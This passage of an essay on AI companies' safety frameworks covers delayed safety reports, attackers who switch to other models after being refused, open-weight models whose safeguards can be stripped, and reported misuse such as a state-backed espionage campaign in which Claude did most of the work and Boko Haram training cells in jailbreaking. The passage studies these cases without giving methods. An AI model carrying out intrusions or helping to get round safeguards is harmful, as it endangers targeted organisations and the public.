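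The delay appeared to break promises that Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. The White House promise covered the results of adversarial testing for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google's own framework contained no such promise, so the company may have complied with it fully. For about three weeks, though, the public could use the model but could not read how well it had withstood attack. Google also didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

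OpenAI was also late, publishing the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. Critics found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 too short. The clearest case is xAI's, because xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

Disputes about substance are harder to settle than disputes about dates. Critics and OpenAI still disagree about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol because the framework's wording allows more than one reading. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

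### Attackers who go elsewhere

Suppose better safeguards on one model stop 36 of the 40 people who would otherwise have got dangerous help from it. If 27 of those 36 then get the same help from a competitor's model, the safeguards have prevented nine cases instead of 36. The developer's test results would be equally good whether or not those 27 people went to a competitor.

Timm and colleagues give some support to this worry, because an attacker whom Claude or GPT refused in July could have turned to Gemini or Grok. However, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that people who try several models may give up, settle for something less severe, or attract attention before they find one that is easy to jailbreak. That model must also be capable enough to do what they want, such as complete a difficult cyber attack.

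Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case for the argument. Users can remove the safeguards and run the models where the developer can't monitor them or ban their accounts. The four companies without a framework, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, all publish weights for many of their models.

A framework can still help with open-weight models before the weights are published. Staff can remove dangerous material from the training data, test how capable a user could make the model by retraining it, and decide not to publish. Once the weights are published, staff can do almost nothing more under the framework.

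Safeguards on closed models are still worth having, but mainly because they delay misuse. If open models match a closed model's dangerous abilities nine months later, the closed model's safeguards can delay a determined attacker by nine months at most. That could be enough time for software companies to fix the flaws that the new models can find. It would help much less against biological weapons, because those defences may take years to build.

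### Misuse that has already happened

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them, with Claude carrying out most of the work. Anthropic detected the activity in September 2025 and banned the accounts.

Anthropic's strictest safeguards were already in force for Opus 4 at the time, but they covered weapons of mass destruction, and its policy had no threshold for cyber attack. The campaign therefore shows that serious misuse can fall entirely outside what a framework covers. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke its framework or that its weapons safeguards were weak. Monitoring limited the damage, but only after the group had entered some organisations' systems.

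Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, cites two other cases in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Google disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Researchers at Cambridge found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives and had trained its cells in jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues also cite lone attackers who used models to plan shootings and bombings.

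These cases show that dangerous people use chatbots and that safeguards don't stop all of them. Nobody publishes a reliable count of attempts, so we can't tell from these cases whether misuse is becoming more or less common. A rise in reported cases might mean more attacks or better monitoring. To judge a framework, we would also need to know which model each attacker used, whether that model had reached a threshold, and what the attacker could have done without it.

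Many of these harms would also be too small for the frameworks to cover. A bombing that killed twenty people, for example, would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute lists other harms that have little to do with capability thresholds, including suicides that chatbots encouraged, according to lawsuits, and the reported use of Grok to make sexual images of minors. A company could follow its framework perfectly and still have to handle all of these harms under its ordinary policies. Google's new TCL for significant harm narrows the gap somewhat, but only for CBRN threats.

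### The case for imperfect frameworks

Defenders of frameworks can accept most of this and still argue that the documents do some good. Anthropic calls its policy a "forcing function" because it pushed the company to build better classifiers. It also hoped competitors would copy the policy in a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar frameworks within months, and some companies have since adopted classifiers against biological misuse. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

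Other companies did copy Anthropic's policy, but government pressure may also have played a part. The White House had obtained companies' promises about safety reports in July 2023, two months before the policy came out.

Disclosure is probably easier to defend as a benefit. Critics could accuse xAI of breaking a commitment over Grok 4 only because xAI had made one in writing. Stelling and colleagues are more skeptical that frameworks can hold companies to account, since so much of the wording is discretionary. They suggest that the current documents may be better understood as tools companies can use to improve their own risk management. That benefit would be modest but useful, and it wouldn't depend on outsiders being able to enforce anything.

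The strongest argument for the frameworks is that a written threshold gives a company a reason to prepare before it discovers a dangerous model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the best safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A company that started only after the discovery would have to choose between a long delay and a release with weak protection. A threshold doesn't guarantee that a company will start early, however. OpenAI, for example, was late in setting its requirements for Critical models.
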